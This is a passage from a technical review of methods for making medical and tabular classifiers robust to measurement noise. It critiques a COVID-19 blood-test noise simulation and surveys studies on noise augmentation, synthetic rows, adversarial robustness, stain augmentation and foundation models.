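Treating the entry as a variance instead of a standard deviation makes the noise larger where the entry is below 1 and smaller where it is above 1. It also makes the noise, as a percentage of the mean, depend on the unit of measurement. The paper's calcium values must be in millimoles per litre, although it labels them as milligrams per decilitre. Their noise would be 12.6% of the mean, but converting them to milligrams per decilitre would reduce it to 6.3%. Biological variation cannot depend on the unit, so the entry only makes sense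 as a standard deviation, whichever the code used.

The biological CV for AST, an enzyme from the liver and other tissues, is 0.52 in infected patients and 0.095 in healthy people. If 0.52 is right, and the diagonal entry is a standard deviation, about 3% of the perturbed AST values of infected patients are below zero, which is impossible in a real sample. The 0.52 may be a misprint for 0.052, which would be close to the 0.051 given for ALT, a related enzyme.

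Of the other 17 blood values, 16 have a lower biological CV in infected patients than in healthy volunteers, and calcium has the same CV in both groups. The CV for white cells is 3.3% in infected patients and 11.1% in volunteers, and for neutrophils it is 1.4% and 14.6%. One would expect the opposite, since people who fall ill and recover over several weeks in hospital should fluctuate more than healthy people.

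The source of some of these figures is also unclear. For the repeated tests, Campagner and colleagues cite *Prediction of ICU admission for COVID-19 patients* (Famiglini, Bini and colleagues, 2021), which used 4,995 complete blood counts. The dataset published with that paper contains 20 blood-count features, age and sex. A blood count does not include AST, LDH or calcium, so the CVs for these and seven other chemical measurements must have come from other data.

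### An unexplained collapse

The noise seems too small to reduce accuracy to chance. Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes. Reducing its AUC from 0.87 to 0.69 would take noise with more than four times the scores' variance within each class. If the diagonal entries are standard deviations, neutrophil percentage is the noisiest feature in the table, and its noise variance is 65% of the variance between patients. Even if the whole score were that noisy, the AUC would fall only to about 0.81.

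If the entries are variances, the noise in calcium is large enough to hide most of the differences between patients. But Campagner and colleagues name the white-cell count and the neutrophil percentage among the most predictive features, and the noise in both is still much smaller than the differences between patients. A classifier that uses them should do better than chance.

The AUC of 0.86 achieved with the remedies also suggests that the perturbed values still distinguished infected from uninfected patients almost as well as the measured ones. Training cannot recover information that noise has removed from a test value, so this conclusion holds unless the noise itself provided new clues.

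The support vector machine's results are odd in another way. An AUC of 0.69 corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.64 if the scores are normally distributed and the threshold is suitable. The accuracy of 0.50 suggests that the threshold no longer suited the scores, as if a systematic offset had shifted them. Random noise with a mean of zero does not shift a linear classifier's average score, although it can shift a nonlinear classifier's.

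Campagner and colleagues checked whether the noise was realistic by comparing the distributions of four predictive features before and after perturbation. They found no significant change (p = 1 for white cells, lymphocytes and neutrophils, and p = 0.104 for AST). The test examines one feature at a time and cannot show whether individual patients kept their values. For example, shuffling the white-cell counts among all patients would destroy the feature's relationship with infection while leaving its distribution unchanged. Independent noise, however, widens the distribution, so the test should have detected enough noise to make these four features useless.

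One possible explanation is that the standard classifiers relied on small differences between closely related features. If two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, their difference has a variance of 0.1. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.05 to each feature doubles the variance of the difference.

Missing values could be another cause. The paper does not describe how the researchers filled the gaps. If they used a typical value, all 799 patients without a creatine kinase result received the same number. A tree could learn to recognise this exact number, and the absence of a test may reflect how doctors judged the patient's condition. Noise in the test data would remove this clue, and noise in the training data would stop the tree from relying on it. This would explain both the collapse and the recovery without much role for biology. A programming error,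 such as rescaling the measured values but not the perturbed ones, is also possible.

### Noise that reveals the diagnosis

The noise may have added clues to the true class, because its size depended on that class. Neutrophils, lymphocytes, monocytes, eosinophils and basophils are the five main types of white cell, and their percentages add up to 100 in a real blood sample. The simulation added independent noise to each percentage, so the total moved away from 100. If the diagonal entries are standard deviations, the total has a standard deviation of 11.1 percentage points for an uninfected patient with average values, but only 2.7 for an infected patient, because the assumed CVs are much smaller for infected patients.

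Someone who knew nothing about COVID-19 could use this to diagnose the simulated patients. A rule that calls patients uninfected if their total is more than 5 points from 100 would be right for 94% of infected patients and 65% of uninfected ones. With the study's mix of patients, it would be 80% accurate, about the same as the best methods on perturbed data. If the entries are variances, the best such rule would still be about 66% accurate.

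This calculation is an original deduction from the published CVs and treats all patients as having average values. It does not show that the classifiers used this rule. On the measured values, where the total is 100, the rule would classify everyone as infected, for an accuracy of only 53%. The best methods reached 80% there, so they had clearly also learned to use the blood values themselves. But unlike the standard classifiers, which trained on measured values, they trained on noise that differed between the classes in the same way as in the test data, so they could have learned such clues.

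The procedure for imprecise data could leak the diagnosis more directly. The SMM and nearest neighbours on distributions also need a distribution for each test patient, and in the procedure as printed, the width of that distribution depends on the patient's true label.

Consider two patients whose neutrophil percentages differ by 5 points, with noise of 2.4 points for infected patients and 10.8 for uninfected ones. Nearest neighbours on distributions gives these squared distances:

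| Test patient | To an infected training patient | To an uninfected training patient |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Uninfected | 2.3 | 0.2 |

In both rows, uninfected training patients appear closer than infected ones, by a factor of about 2 when the test patient is infected and more than 10 when the test patient is uninfected. The test patient's label changes this factor even though the measured difference is the same. The method also has a general bias towards calling patients uninfected, so whether the label's effect raises accuracy depends on the other features.

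The resampling forest may avoid this leak. Its ordinary trees can classify a new patient from exact values, and the printed algorithm describes only their training. The classifiers trained on noisy copies also receive exact values at test time. For these methods, the true label affects the test only through the amount of noise in the perturbed values.

The published procedure is not enough to determine what the code did. The journal article says the code is on GitHub, but gives a placeholder for anonymous review instead of the address. *Robust Learning Methods for Imprecise Data and Cautious Inference*, Campagner's doctoral thesis, which reprints the preprint, lists several public repositories, including scikit-weak, a library for learning from imprecise data, and code for an earlier COVID-19 project. None has a name that identifies this experiment. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion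 that the procedure as printed would use the test label, but not that the reported results depended on it.

### Matched noise

Even with a sound noise model, the experiment would have favoured the remedies, because they trained on noise that matched the test noise. Campagner and colleagues did not test what happens when the training CVs are too large or too small. A developer could easily make that mistake, since the total CV for white cells is nearly twice as large across days as within one morning. The experiment also did not test noise that affects several features together, or a systematic offset between instruments.

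They acknowledge some of these limits. They assumed Gaussian noise that was independent between features, and recommend models that represent relationships between them. They also call for tests on other medical problems, further work on the theory, and studies that measure each patient several times. They consider their separate CVs for infected and uninfected patients a weak assumption, meaning one that requires little of the data. Illness plausibly changes how much a person's blood values vary, but the simulation turns any error in these CVs into a difference between the classes that a classifier can exploit.

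Other researchers could test several of these explanations by repeating the experiment with the same CVs for both classes. If the methods trained with noise then lost much of their accuracy on perturbed data, they had probably relied on class-dependent noise. To test the effect of missing values, researchers could leave out the features with many gaps and see whether the standard classifiers still collapse. These tests need no new blood samples, because patient data from the group's earlier study, *Development, evaluation, and validation of machine learning models for COVID-19 detection*, are public.

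Campagner and colleagues used the repeated blood counts from infected patients only to estimate the size of the noise, but these counts could also have served as test data. A classifier trained on other patients' blood counts could classify successive real samples from the same person, which would show how often its prediction changes. The samples would have to be close together in time, because the patients' illness and treatment also changed during their stay.

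## Experiments on tabular data

The large gains in the COVID-19 simulation came from a single dataset, with the same noise model in training and testing. Gains on other tables have been smaller or less consistent. Researchers have augmented training data with noise or ranges around measured values, rows from learned generators, and extra cases of a rare class. Of these, only noise and ranges directly represent measurement error.

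### Noise and ranges

Wang, Lin and Su (2021), in *Predicting Disease Progress with Imprecise Lab Test Results*, trained a neural network to predict the course of hyperthyroidism, an overactive thyroid. They had data from 2,460 patients at a Shanghai hospital and kept 500 of them for testing. The network used blood results from a patient's first months to predict three hormone levels and an antibody level two years later. The researchers checked whether it correctly predicted each level as normal or abnormal.

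They treated each measured value as accurate only to within 10% and averaged the loss over that range, giving more weight to values close to the measurement. To approximate this average, they made ten altered copies of the training data, with shifts of 1% in the first copy and 10% in the last, and trained the network on the original data and then on each copy in turn. But the printed algorithm never applies the weights, so the method is in effect augmentation with noise that grows during training. The final round, which can partly overwrite what the network learned earlier, uses the copy with the largest shifts, which should count least.

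Averaged over ten runs, this network was more accurate on all four measures than one trained with the ordinary loss, by 4% for the antibody. When the researchers also shifted the test values, its accuracy fell more slowly as the shifts grew. The test shifts came from the same 10% ranges as the training shifts. The paper describes no control network trained for eleven rounds on unaltered data, so longer training may explain some of the gain. Using 10% for all four measures is also crude, since within-subject variation differs widely between substances.

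A decision tree can use a whole distribution for each value by dividing a record between branches. *Decision Trees for Uncertain Data* (Tsang, Kao and colleagues, 2011) compared such trees with ordinary trees trained on the mean of each distribution. On ten public datasets, the trees that used distributions were generally more accurate. For nine of the datasets, the researchers simulated the uncertainty around the recorded values in both training and test data, so the training noise again matched the test noise.

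The tenth dataset contains real repeated readings from 640 recordings of nine men pronouncing Japanese vowels. Each recording has between 7 and 29 readings of 12 acoustic features, and the task is to identify the speaker. The gain on this dataset does not depend on a simulated noise model. However, the readings follow a sound as it changes, and some speakers' voices may change more than others', so the spread of the readings may itself help identify the speaker.

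Chuah and colleagues measured how sensitive classifiers are to noise, without testing a remedy. They used blood samples from 159 children, 83 of whom had autism, and tuned six classifiers, each using five of 24 measured metabolites. As described earlier, they added noise before splitting the data, so each classifier trained and was tested on equally noisy values. At the highest level, the Gaussian noise had the same standard deviation as the metabolite itself:

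| Classifier | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with the most noise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Support vector machine | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| Neural network | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| Partial least squares | 93.8% | 91.1% |
| Random forest | 91.7% | 84.7% |

The random forest lost the most accuracy, but it had only 16 trees and used a different set of metabolites, so the result is weak evidence about random forests in general.

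The first four classifiers lost almost no accuracy, which is surprising. If the metabolites are normally distributed with the same covariance in both groups, a rough calculation suggests that noise this large should reduce an accuracy of 94% to at most 88%. The accuracy should fall to about 84% if the five metabolites are also independent and equally informative. The noise may have been smaller than described, or the 48 test samples may have been unusually easy to classify.

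Chuah and colleagues also replaced a share of the values with random draws. Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points for every 10% of values replaced, until it reached chance. This is a harsher perturbation because a replaced value keeps no information about the original. Neither experiment includes a classifier trained on exact values and tested on noisy ones, so they cannot show whether training on noisy values makes a classifier more robust to them.

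Developers also use noisy copies to defend against attackers. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on noisy copies of different subsets of features and used a random selection of the classifiers for each prediction. They report greater resistance to attack on synthetic datasets, but the overall result does not show how much the noise contributed.

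### Generated rows under attack

In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran the largest of these experiments, training more than 200 neural networks of five designs. Their five datasets cover phishing web addresses (11,430 records), loans (1.2 million), botnet traffic (198,128), malware (17,584) and survival in intensive care (91,713). They tuned the networks for cross-validated AUC.

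The researchers trained five generators on each dataset and produced 100 times as many synthetic rows as real ones, but each training batch contained equal numbers of both. A sixth method, Cutmix, built new rows by taking half the features from each of two rows of the same class. They trained the networks with and without these rows, and with and without adversarial training.

They then attacked correctly classified cases from one class, such as phishing addresses. The attacks could change a case only by a limited distance and had to obey the rules of the data; for example, a hostname cannot be longer than the whole web address. The reported "accuracy" is the percentage of cases in the attacked class that the network classifies correctly, which is usually called recall. These are results for three of the designs on the phishing data:

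| Network | Synthetic rows | Ordinary training, unaltered | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, unaltered | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | None | 93.6% | 8.9% | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| TabTransformer | CTGAN | 94.2% | 25.3% | 93.0% | 66.0% |
| TabTransformer | Cutmix | 90.4% | 1.8% | 85.0% | 40.3% |
| RLN | None | 94.4% | 10.8% | 95.2% | 56.2% |
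| RLN | CTGAN | 94.2% | 21.9% | 93.8% | 62.5% |
| RLN | Cutmix | 94.1% | 8.6% | 94.3% | 60.8% |
| STG | None | 93.3% | 58.0% | 94.3% | 90.0% |
| STG | CTGAN | 92.2% | 69.3% | 93.9% | 79.8% |
| STG | Cutmix | 79.4% | 39.7% | 75.5% | 42.7% |

Adding synthetic rows from CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tables, to ordinary training more than doubled recall under attack for two networks, but adversarial training without synthetic rows did far better. Adding CTGAN rows to adversarial training raised recall under attack by 6 to 9 points for TabTransformer and RLN and lowered it by 10 points for STG. Rows from GOGGLE, which models relationships between features as a graph, reduced RLN's recall under attack from 10.8% to 3.9% in ordinary training but raised it from 56.2% to 66.1% in adversarial training.

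Recall alone can make a useless network look robust. A fourth design, TabNet, kept 94.8% recall under attack after ordinary training with CTGAN rows, but it labelled so many harmless addresses as phishing that its accuracy on unaltered data was only 70%. On the intensive-care data, three designs had 100% recall under attack after adversarial training with CTGAN rows, because they predicted that every patient would die. Simonetto and colleagues exclude such collapsed networks from their main comparisons, but the remaining results still include milder shifts of the same kind. On the phishing data, for example, adversarial training raised STG's recall under attack from 58% to 90% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered data from 92% to 86%.

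The AUC avoids this problem because it does not depend on the threshold. In ordinary training, CTGAN lowered the AUC in 18 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset for which Simonetto and colleagues report augmentation, although they call it the best augmentation for performance on unaltered data. On the phishing, loan and intensive-care data, none of the six augmentation methods raised any network's AUC by more than 0.001.

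On the loan data, a network called VIME had a recall of 10.4% under attack after adversarial training alone. Adding rows generated by TVAE, which is based on a variational autoencoder, raised this to 66.1%. Recall on unaltered data also rose, from 65.5% to 67.8%, while the AUC fell slightly, from 0.713 to 0.705.

With adversarial training, at least one of the six augmentation methods beat no augmentation in 16 of 20 combinations. This comparison favours augmentation because only one of the six methods has to do better. Simonetto and colleagues repeated each attack with five random seeds, but apparently on the same trained network, since the results on unaltered data did not vary. Retraining could change the results by several points.

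The benchmark has limited relevance to measurement noise, because an attacker searches for the most harmful change, and a random perturbation of the same size usually does far less damage. It also leaves out attacks on tree ensembles, although XGBoost, a popular version of gradient boosting, had a higher AUC than every network on the unaltered data in four of the five datasets.

Perturbed records also have to remain possible. On the phishing data, TabTransformer's recall was 8.9% when the attack took the rules of the data into account, but 82.5% when it ignored them, because impossible inputs counted as failed attacks. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool that gives less weight to implausible perturbations, such as a record that belongs to two mutually exclusive categories. Random noise can break such rules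 too, as in the COVID-19 simulation, where the percentages of white-cell types no longer added up to 100.

### Recognising the generator

Basuki and Kurniasih (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection*, used the same type of generator for training and testing. Their classifiers used 78 features to sort network connections into normal traffic and seven kinds of attack. The training set had 645,245 records, to which they added 14,662 synthetic ones for three rare classes.

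Adding synthetic rows raised a TabTransformer's average F1 score over the classes, which combines precision and recall, from 83.0% to 86.5% on real test data. A random forest scored 96.1% with or without synthetic rows.

In the first robustness test, Basuki and Kurniasih replaced real attacks with synthetic ones from the generator. Every classifier trained without synthetic rows failed completely, while nearly every classifier trained with them did at least as well as on real attacks. This mainly shows that the classifiers had learned to recognise the generator's output. The infiltration class had only 29 real training records, too few for the generator to reproduce its distribution. A TabTransformer trained on the generator's poor imitations of this class still recognised new ones, but one trained on noisy copies of the real records recognised none of them. Basuki and Kurniasih themselves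 recommend testing with an independent generator or a standard attack.

The second test used noise that did not come from the generator. They added Gaussian noise to normal connections and counted how often a correct classification turned into a false alarm:

| Classifier | Synthetic rows | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | No | 1.6% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| TabTransformer | Yes | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
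| Shallow neural network | No | 4.4% | 27.1% | 38.4% |
| Shallow neural network | Yes | 2.7% | 17.8% | 31.0% |
| Decision tree | No | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.1% |
| Decision tree | Yes | 39.1% | 37.3% | 49.1% |
| Random forest | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random forest | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Synthetic rows reduced false alarms for the shallow network but made little difference to the TabTransformer, which had slightly more at the two higher noise levels. They raised the decision tree's false alarms to as much as 49%. The random forest had no false alarms with or without synthetic rows and also had the best F1 score, so the choice of classifier mattered more than augmentation.

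Basuki and Kurniasih also tried replacing the synthetic infiltration records with noisy copies of real ones (Gaussian noise of 0.05). The TabTransformer's false alarms at that noise level jumped to 9.3%. They attribute this to the network associating noise with infiltration, the only class with noisy copies. The COVID-19 simulation carries the same risk, because the amount of noise there also depended on the class.

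### A small medical dataset

Synthetic records are especially appealing when there are few patients. In *Data-augmented machine learning refines the effective-concentration estimate for eculizumab*, Fernández, Alfonso-González and colleagues (2026) used 390 measurements from patients treated with eculizumab, an antibody that blocks an immune protein. They predicted from the drug's concentration in the blood whether it had blocked the protein almost completely. After comparing 31 combinations of classifier and preprocessing, all with default settings, they chose logistic regression. They then added synthetic records to the training data and tested on 78 real measurements.

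Balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the two classes, rose from 0.943 to 0.951, which amounts to one more correct prediction. The AUC stayed at 0.977 and could hardly have changed, because a logistic regression with one feature ranks patients by that feature regardless of the records it trains on. In cross-validation, however, the AUC rose from 0.917 to 0.952, which suggests that the researchers evaluated the model on synthetic records there as well as real ones.

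Fernández and colleagues describe a control trained only on real records and matched in size to the augmented data. But they had 312 real training records and sampled them without replacement, so the control set must have been smaller than a training set with all 312 plus synthetic ones. They also write in the methods section that they fitted the generator to all 390 measurements, including the 78 for testing, but in the results section that the test data never informed it.

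The main reported benefit was a more precise estimate of the concentration at which the drug has a 50% chance of blocking the protein almost completely. With eight synthetic records for each real one, the width of the 95% confidence interval fell from 179 to 15 micrograms per millilitre. The researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the real records while keeping the synthetic ones fixed, so only a ninth of the data varied. That alone would shrink the interval to about a ninth of its width, or 20 micrograms per millilitre. The synthetic records came from a generator fitted to the same measurements, so they added no independent evidence about the drug. The researchers also did not perturb the concentrations, so the study does not test robustness to measurement error.

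### Balancing the classes

For the classification test, Fernández and colleagues added enough synthetic records to make the two classes equally common. They acknowledge that the one extra correct prediction came from a shift in the threshold, not from a better ranking of patients. Studies of SMOTE and similar methods have found the same pattern.

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh et al., 2022) tested logistic regression, with and without a ridge penalty, on simulated data and on data from patients with ovarian tumours. The classes were balanced by removing common cases, duplicating rare ones, or using SMOTE. None of these methods increased the AUC, and all led the models to greatly overestimate the risk of the rarer outcome. Balancing gave a better trade-off between missed cases and false alarms at the usual threshold, but moving the threshold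 had a similar effect.

Carriero and colleagues extended the comparison to machine-learning methods such as random forests and gradient boosting in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. Models trained without imbalance correction were calibrated as well as or better than corrected ones, and recalibrating the corrected models did not always fix their miscalibration.

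These studies did not test perturbed inputs, and there is little reason to expect balancing to help with them. Balancing changes how often each class occurs in training, whereas robustness depends on how a prediction responds when a patient's values change. In the earlier example, balancing raised a predicted risk of 0.10 to about 0.5. Suppose measurement noise moves that patient's log-odds by 0.2 in either direction. Before balancing, the prediction varies between 0.08 and 0.12, far below a threshold of 0.5. After balancing, it varies between 0.45 and 0.55, so the diagnosis can change from one blood sample to the next. The model is no more sensitive to noise, but different patients are now borderline. If more patients have risks near 0.10 than near 0.50, balancing increases the flip rate.

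SMOTE spreads training points through the feature space, which can have a smoothing effect, but the spread depends on the distance between neighbouring patients rather than on how much one patient's values vary. As a dataset grows, neighbours get closer and SMOTE adds less variation, while measurement noise stays the same.

### Tabular foundation models

Most of these experiments use classifiers trained from scratch on one dataset. Tabular foundation models, by contrast, are neural networks pretrained on many synthetic tables. Such a network takes labelled training records as context and classifies new cases without changing its weights. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the recent model TabPFN-3 on 272 datasets, describes these models as the state of the art for small and medium-sized tables.

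Noisy copies cannot regularise these models' weights, which are fixed, so they can affect predictions only through the context. The model might treat ten copies of one patient as ten patients and become overconfident. Context size also limits how many copies can be included. Pretraining for an early model, TabPFN-v1, used contexts of up to 1,024 records. The newer TabICLv2 handles about 48,000, roughly half the size of the augmented training set in the COVID-19 study.

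In *VIP-COP*, Chen, Ding and Akoglu (2026) developed a method for selecting the most useful records and features for the context. They tested it on 38 classification datasets, including versions enlarged to up to 50,000 records by blending pairs of training records. With TabICLv2, their method improved balanced accuracy on the enlarged data by 1.9% to 5.8% over other ways of choosing or using the context. These comparisons all start from the same enlarged table, so they do not show whether adding synthetic records to the context helps.

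The augmentation may have been faulty, because the paper's formula gives each blended record the label of the original that contributed less to it. This may be a misprint, but if the code does the same, the method mislabels many records that blend two classes, and part of the benefit of selection would come from removing those mislabeled records.

Chen and colleagues also replaced half of the records or half of the features in the training data with noise. With TabICLv2, their selection method then outperformed the alternatives by 7.0% to 8.7%. They did not perturb the cases to be classified, so the result concerns only corrupted training data.

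In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) found that small adversarial changes to the test inputs substantially lowered accuracy, even with the context unchanged. Gradually replacing context records with adversarially perturbed ones made the models more robust without changing their weights. Altering the training examples can therefore help a pretrained model withstand deliberate attacks, but the experiment did not test random variation between two measurements of the same patient.

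## Experiments on medical images and signals

Imaging studies test classifiers on data from a second hospital more often than studies of tabular data, which seldom do. Developers of image classifiers usually know why images differ between sites; laboratories use different dyes and scanners, for example. They can imitate these differences in training and then test on real images from hospitals or devices that supplied no training data. Some gains have been very large, mainly when the training images came from one place and the simulated variation resembled the real difference.

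A change of scanner alone can greatly reduce a classifier's performance. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, used images of 200 breast tumours from four scanners to train detectors of dividing cells. The average F1 score was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when the training images came from a single other scanner. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports performance losses in 11 of 14 comparisons between scanners. The losses were largest for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), moderate for X-rays and smallest for computed tomography.

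### Stain colour in pathology

Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue, which laboratories stain to make the structure visible. The most common stain combines haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue, with eosin, which colours the surrounding tissue pink. The exact shades depend on how each laboratory prepares its slides, so a classifier trained on one laboratory's slides may fail on another's.

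Colour augmentation randomly changes the colours of the training images. Colour normalisation converts all images, in training and in use, to the same standard colours. In *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) compared the two on four tasks: detecting dividing cells in breast tissue, metastases in lymph nodes and epithelium in prostate tissue, and distinguishing nine tissue types in bowel cancer. They trained neural networks only on slides from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and tested them on nine other sets of images, eight from other laboratories and one from Radboud with different staining and scanning.

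Their most successful colour augmentation has three steps:

1. Estimate how much of each dye every pixel contains.
2. Randomly change the amount of each dye separately.
3. Convert the result back to ordinary colours.

The table averages the published AUCs over the nine test sets. All the networks also trained on images with random changes in orientation, size, shape, noise, blur, brightness and contrast.

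| Normalisation | Without colour augmentation | With colour augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.716 | 0.949 |
| Classical method that separates the dyes | 0.872 | 0.915 |
| Neural network | 0.933 | 0.946 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 0.939 | Not applicable |

Colour augmentation worked at least as well as the best normalisation, and combining them gave no further gain on average. The largest improvement was on lymph nodes from a hospital in Utrecht, where the AUC rose from 0.177 to 0.968. An AUC of 0.177 is far worse than chance, so the network had learned to associate healthy tissue at Radboud with colours that tumours had in Utrecht, or the reverse.

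The type of variation mattered far more than its size. When Tellez and colleagues made the changes in dye four times as large, the average AUC was 0.944, almost the same as before. Networks trained with changes in shape, noise and blur, but not in colour, brightness or contrast, ranked 37th of the 38 combinations tested. Colour augmentation reduced performance on Radboud's own test images by less than 1%.

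A difference in staining is close to a systematic offset, because it shifts all of a laboratory's images in a similar direction. In the linear example with one feature, correcting an offset worked much better than training with added noise. Augmentation does better here than in that example because a network that stops relying on colour can still use the shape and arrangement of cells. The greyscale result suggests that the network loses little by ignoring colour. Tellez and colleagues point out that greyscale images ranked below the best methods, so colour helped somewhat, but the average difference in AUC was only 0.010.

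The study used few slides. For the lymph nodes, the networks trained on four slides from Radboud, and each of the four outside hospitals supplied ten. The AUCs measure how well the networks classified small patches of tissue, not how well they diagnosed patients.

### Scans from unseen sites

MRI and ultrasound scans vary in more ways than stained slides, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *When Unseen Domain Generalization is Unnecessary?*, applied nine transformations in sequence, each with a probability of 0.5. The transformations changed sharpness, blur, noise, brightness, contrast, overall intensity, rotation, scale and shape. The task was to outline an organ or part of one, which is called segmentation. They measured success by the Dice score, which is 100 if the predicted and true regions match exactly and 0 if they do not overlap.

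One study trained networks on small datasets to outline three structures: the prostate (26 MRI scans), the left atrium of the heart (16 MRI scans) and the left ventricle of the heart (eight ultrasound scans). It then tested them on seven datasets from other sources, of 10 to 100 scans each. The average Dice score was 49.8 for networks trained with random cropping alone and 80.0 for those trained with nine transformations. On new scans from the training source, the scores were 89.1 and 91.6, so testing only on that source would have shown little of the benefit.

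Adding only random noise raised the average on unseen datasets to 59.0. Zhang and colleagues also tried CycleGAN, a generative network that converts unseen scans to the style of the training scans. It reached 63.5, although it had access to images from the test sources. On one heart dataset of 100 scans, each transformation alone scored below 13, while all nine together scored 65.5, probably because the scans differed from the training scans in several ways at once.

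For the prostate, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 465 scans from medical centres around the world. These are the average Dice scores on the same three outside datasets, which contain 208 scans:

| Training data | Random cropping only | All nine transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Small public dataset | 65.1 | 84.0 |
| 465 scans from many centres | 87.4 | 89.8 |

Augmentation added 19 points with the small dataset but only 2 with the large one. The large dataset, which contained real scans from many centres, also gave better results without augmentation than the small dataset did with it. The experiment does not separate the effect of more scans from that of more centres, but it suggests that augmentation mostly makes up for variety missing from the training data.

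### Foundation models and real variation

Many recent pathology classifiers start from a foundation model, a large neural network pretrained on tissue images. It converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a smaller classifier uses as input. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining on millions of images does not remove the problems caused by differences in staining and scanners.

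*When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) tests models on a collection of bowel tissue images with and without stain normalisation. The models' average balanced accuracy was 94.0% with it and 86.9% without it. Averaging predictions over rotated and mirrored copies of each test image recovered only 0.3 percentage points of the difference. As in the study by Tellez and colleagues, augmentation helped little when it imitated a type of variation that was not causing the errors.

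The strongest recent methods train on real variation in stains and scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduces SPECTRA, which uses a public dataset of 46 human tissue types. The dataset's creators stained neighbouring slices with 13 versions of the standard stain and scanned each on seven scanners. SPECTRA trains on 50 of the 91 combinations of stain and scanner. For each small image, the model must find the image of the same location under another combination among 900 candidates. All the candidates share one stain and scanner, so the model can't use either to identify the match. The number of parameters trained is less than 5% of the number in the original model.

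The researchers applied SPECTRA to seven foundation models and measured their robustness with images from 34 medical centres. For each image, they counted two kinds of neighbour among the most similar embeddings: *A*, images of the same tissue class from another centre, and *B*, images of another class from the same centre. The robustness index is *A*/(*A* + *B*), so a low value means that the embedding reflects the centre more than the tissue. The index rose for every model, most for the initially weakest (from 0.47 to 0.84) and least for the initially strongest (from 0.86 to 0.91).

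These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training. Classification improved much less. Across 38 tasks on a separate collection of cancer slides, the average AUC rose by 0.009 to 0.038, for example from 0.675 to 0.698 for the UNI2-h model. On the images used for the robustness index, the average accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier changed by at most 0.005. Calibration got worse for four of the seven models. None of these tests measures diagnostic accuracy in a new hospital.

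Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report similar results for ten models in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. They work for a company and have not disclosed the training method, so it is unclear whether synthetic or real variation was responsible. The SPECTRA study does not compare its method with synthetic colour augmentation, so it is also unclear how much the real rescanned tissue adds.

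Another option is to include labelled examples from the target site. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) compared two sites and found that including even a small share of data from the target site quickly improved performance.

### Generated images

Developers can also train a generator to produce new images instead of transforming existing ones. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) did this with diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. They specified the diagnosis for each generated image, and sometimes also the hospital or the patient's sex, and added the images to the real training data. They measured accuracy and the fairness gap, which is the difference in performance between groups of patients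 or between hospitals.

Their pathology experiment used lymph-node images from three hospitals for training, a fourth for choosing the model, and a fifth for the final test. The labelled dataset contained 455,954 images, and the generator also learned from 1.8 million unlabelled images from the training hospitals. Combining generated images with colour augmentation gave the best results on the 85,054 images from the test hospital. Accuracy was 48.5% higher in relative terms than without any augmentation, but only 3.2% higher than with colour augmentation alone. Colour augmentation alone must therefore have improved accuracy by about 44%, so the generator contributed little of the total gain.

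For chest X-rays, Ktena and colleagues trained on 201,055 images from one public collection and tested on 17,723 from another. Compared with a classifier pretrained on a large collection of ordinary images, generated images raised the average AUC for five conditions by 5.2% in relative terms and reduced the performance gap between the sexes by 44.6%. Neither the generator nor the classifier was trained on images from the test collection, so the experiment tested transfer to new data.

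The skin experiment produced the largest gain but is a weaker test of transfer. The labelled training data came from 16,530 cases in the United States, and the main outside test used 6,639 images from Australia. Ktena and colleagues also deliberately unbalanced the training data by keeping at most 100 examples from the less common sex. With this training data, sensitivity to three types of skin cancer was 27.3% higher than the baseline on American images and 63.5% higher on Australian ones. The gap between the sexes on the Australian images also shrank by a factor of 7.5. However, the generator had trained on unlabelled images from the Australian source. A hospital could train the generator on its own unlabelled images before adopting a classifier, but the result does not show how the method would perform at a site that had supplied no images.

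Generated images can also have doubtful labels. In their preprint, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) asked dermatologists to assess 488 generated skin images. On average, the dermatologists considered only half of them good enough for a diagnosis. Their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, compared with 54% for real images in a separate assessment. Ktena and colleagues suggest that the generator helps because it produces unusually typical examples of each disease. If so, its images give the classifier less training on borderline cases, where perturbing the input is most likely to change the prediction.

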